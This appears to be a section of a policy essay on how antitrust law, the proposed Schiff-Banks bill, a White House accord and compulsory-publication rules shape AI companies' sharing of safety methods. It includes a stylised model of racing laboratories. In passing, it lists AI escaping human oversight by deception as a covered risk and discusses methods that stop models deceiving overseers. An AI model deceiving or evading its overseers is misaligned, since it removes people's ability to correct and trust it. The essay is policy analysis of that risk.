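The announcement described sharing information about dangers, but apparently not about remedies. A member that discovers a new way to trick AI models can warn the others while keeping its fix private. Warnings are easier to share than fixes because all the members face the same attackers, whereas a good fix may win customers. The forum also funds independent safety research, whose results may reach more people than what members tell one another privately.

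### The Schiff-Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill (S. 5105) in July 2026 to create an antitrust safe harbour, a rule that lets competitors share specified information without breaking antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let companies exchange "information or assistance" about certain AI risks. Assistance includes software, data and staff. The risks include:

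- theft of AI models by hostile countries
- help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons
- damage to critical infrastructure
- AI that escapes human oversight, including by deception
- AI that improves itself in a way that makes the other dangers more likely.

The bill doesn't name alignment methods, but it seems to cover many of them. It protects exchanges meant to prevent or mitigate a listed risk, which would include sharing a training method that stops a model from deceiving its overseers. Sharing a method that only stops a travel chatbot from giving bad advice probably wouldn't qualify.

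Many safety methods fall between these two cases. Security must be the "exclusive purpose" of the exchange, and no more than an insubstantial part may serve anything else. The company that receives the information must also use it for security and have controls to limit other uses. But a model that is honest with its overseers is likely to be more honest with customers too, so a plaintiff could argue that the two companies' real purpose was to improve their products. The companies would have to prove otherwise. Selling a safety method for profit would be even harder to defend.

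The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI development if the companies first notified the Department of Justice. The notice would have to describe the danger and the proposed restriction, but the public could not see it. The government could still ask a court to stop any exchange or delay likely to increase the listed risks overall.

The bill does not require anyone to share or publish, so two leading companies could exchange safety methods privately and leave smaller developers without them. It also would not change the market lead. In the five-company example, the inventor would still gain 4 and lose 6 by sharing, so it would withhold its method.

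The bill's supporters have mostly talked about threats. A July statement from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill chiefly as a defence against Chinese espionage. Google's representative welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and for working on standards and benchmarks. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI came closest to addressing the withholding of safety solutions, arguing that once companies can coordinate without legal risk "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, likewise argue that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation.

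The bill's best chance of passing was as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said in September that it had become part of the defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. It was therefore uncertain whether the final defence bill would include the measure, and according to Claims Journal, any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026.

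### Do companies need permission?

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal reports that he compared this collaboration with airlines helping one another on safety. Lehane did not say whether the three companies were exchanging methods, warnings or only plans.

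His claim is plausible for safety findings but more doubtful for a joint slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a few days earlier. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The suit could make lawyers nervous about any meeting between these companies, even though it doesn't concern the sharing of safety findings.

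Officials have been wary of an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption to let them agree on limits to development. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Another senior American official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

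Suspicion of a broad antitrust exemption is reasonable, since companies that agree to slow down could also protect their profits. It is less reasonable to suspect an exemption limited to safety methods, particularly if the companies publish them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that people were still debating in November whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

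On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its terms. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

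None of these terms requires a company to share a safety finding. The meetings might lead to some sharing, because companies would struggle to agree on best practices without describing their own. But the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds that the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. An auditor could therefore learn about an excellent safety method that the rest of the industry never sees.

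### Making publication compulsory

A government could order AI companies to publish their findings. The effects would depend heavily on whether the order covered capability findings, which help build more powerful AI, or safety findings.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories racing to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In its main scenario, they spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If every laboratory had to publish its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each would also bear the full added danger of its own research, because its findings would advance all three. The laboratories would then slow down to the pace they would choose together, finishing in 69 months with a 6% risk.

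Those figures describe an ideal case and depend on invented inputs. A company could keep some research secret or publish it late, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who could use everything the laboratories published. A law that made powerful methods public could therefore make the world more dangerous, even if it slowed the companies that had to obey it.

In the model, making safety research 25% more productive at every laboratory would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same speed. They respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. The model doesn't directly test the publication of safety findings, but sharing them might raise productivity by this much. Sharing would then still be worthwhile, though the faster racing would cancel about a quarter of the benefit.

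Compulsory publication also affects whether companies do the research. In the model, publishing capability findings slows the race because companies can no longer gain a lead from them. For the same reason, compulsory publication could discourage companies from looking for safety methods. The five-company example gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The table assumes that the method is useful for two years, and counts everyone's benefit as the accident harm the method prevents.

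| What happens to the method | Worth to the inventor | Worth to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor keeps it secret | 7 | 105 |
| The inventor publishes after six months | 5.5 | 420 |
| The inventor publishes at once | 5 | 525 |

A company that expected to spend 6 on the research would do it only if it could keep the result secret. But each published method does five times as much good as a secret one, so requiring companies to publish immediately would do more good as long as they still found more than a fifth of the methods they would otherwise have found.

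They might not, because every company would also gain 5 from a method that somebody else paid to find, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Encouraging them with a six-month delay would raise the inventor's reward by only half a unit and cost everyone else far more. Paying the inventor 2 for publishing at once would make up for the whole loss.

A law that requires companies to publish safety research, or pays them for it, must define safety research, and companies would have a reason to get around the definition. They could avoid publishing a method for reducing deception by calling it "product quality", or get paid for ordinary product improvements by calling them safety work. Regulators could define the work by the danger it addresses, as the Schiff-Banks bill does, but most disputes would concern methods that also make products better.

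A duty to publish warnings could make companies look for fewer dangers. The law professors A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modelled this problem in a 2012 article and found that firms learn more about the risks of their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can stay silent about bad results. A disclosure law for AI should therefore also require certain tests, so that companies can't avoid reporting dangers by not looking for them.

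California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to publish their safety research, and they can remove trade secrets from the documents they release.

Governments could start by requiring companies to register safety studies, as American law has done for many clinical trials since 2007. A company would record the aim of each large study at the start and publish the results within a year, unless an independent reviewer agreed that they were too dangerous to publish. Outsiders could then see how many studies had unpublished results, which they can't do now.

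Experience in medicine suggests that such a rule needs enforcement. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to report results under the American rules, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. Regulators had not fined anybody. AI companies could leave studies out even more easily, because their agents can run hundreds of small experiments without involving outsiders, such as the hospitals and patients in a medical trial. A register limited to studies that use more than a set amount of computing power would miss some good ideas, but inspectors could check it against the company's records.
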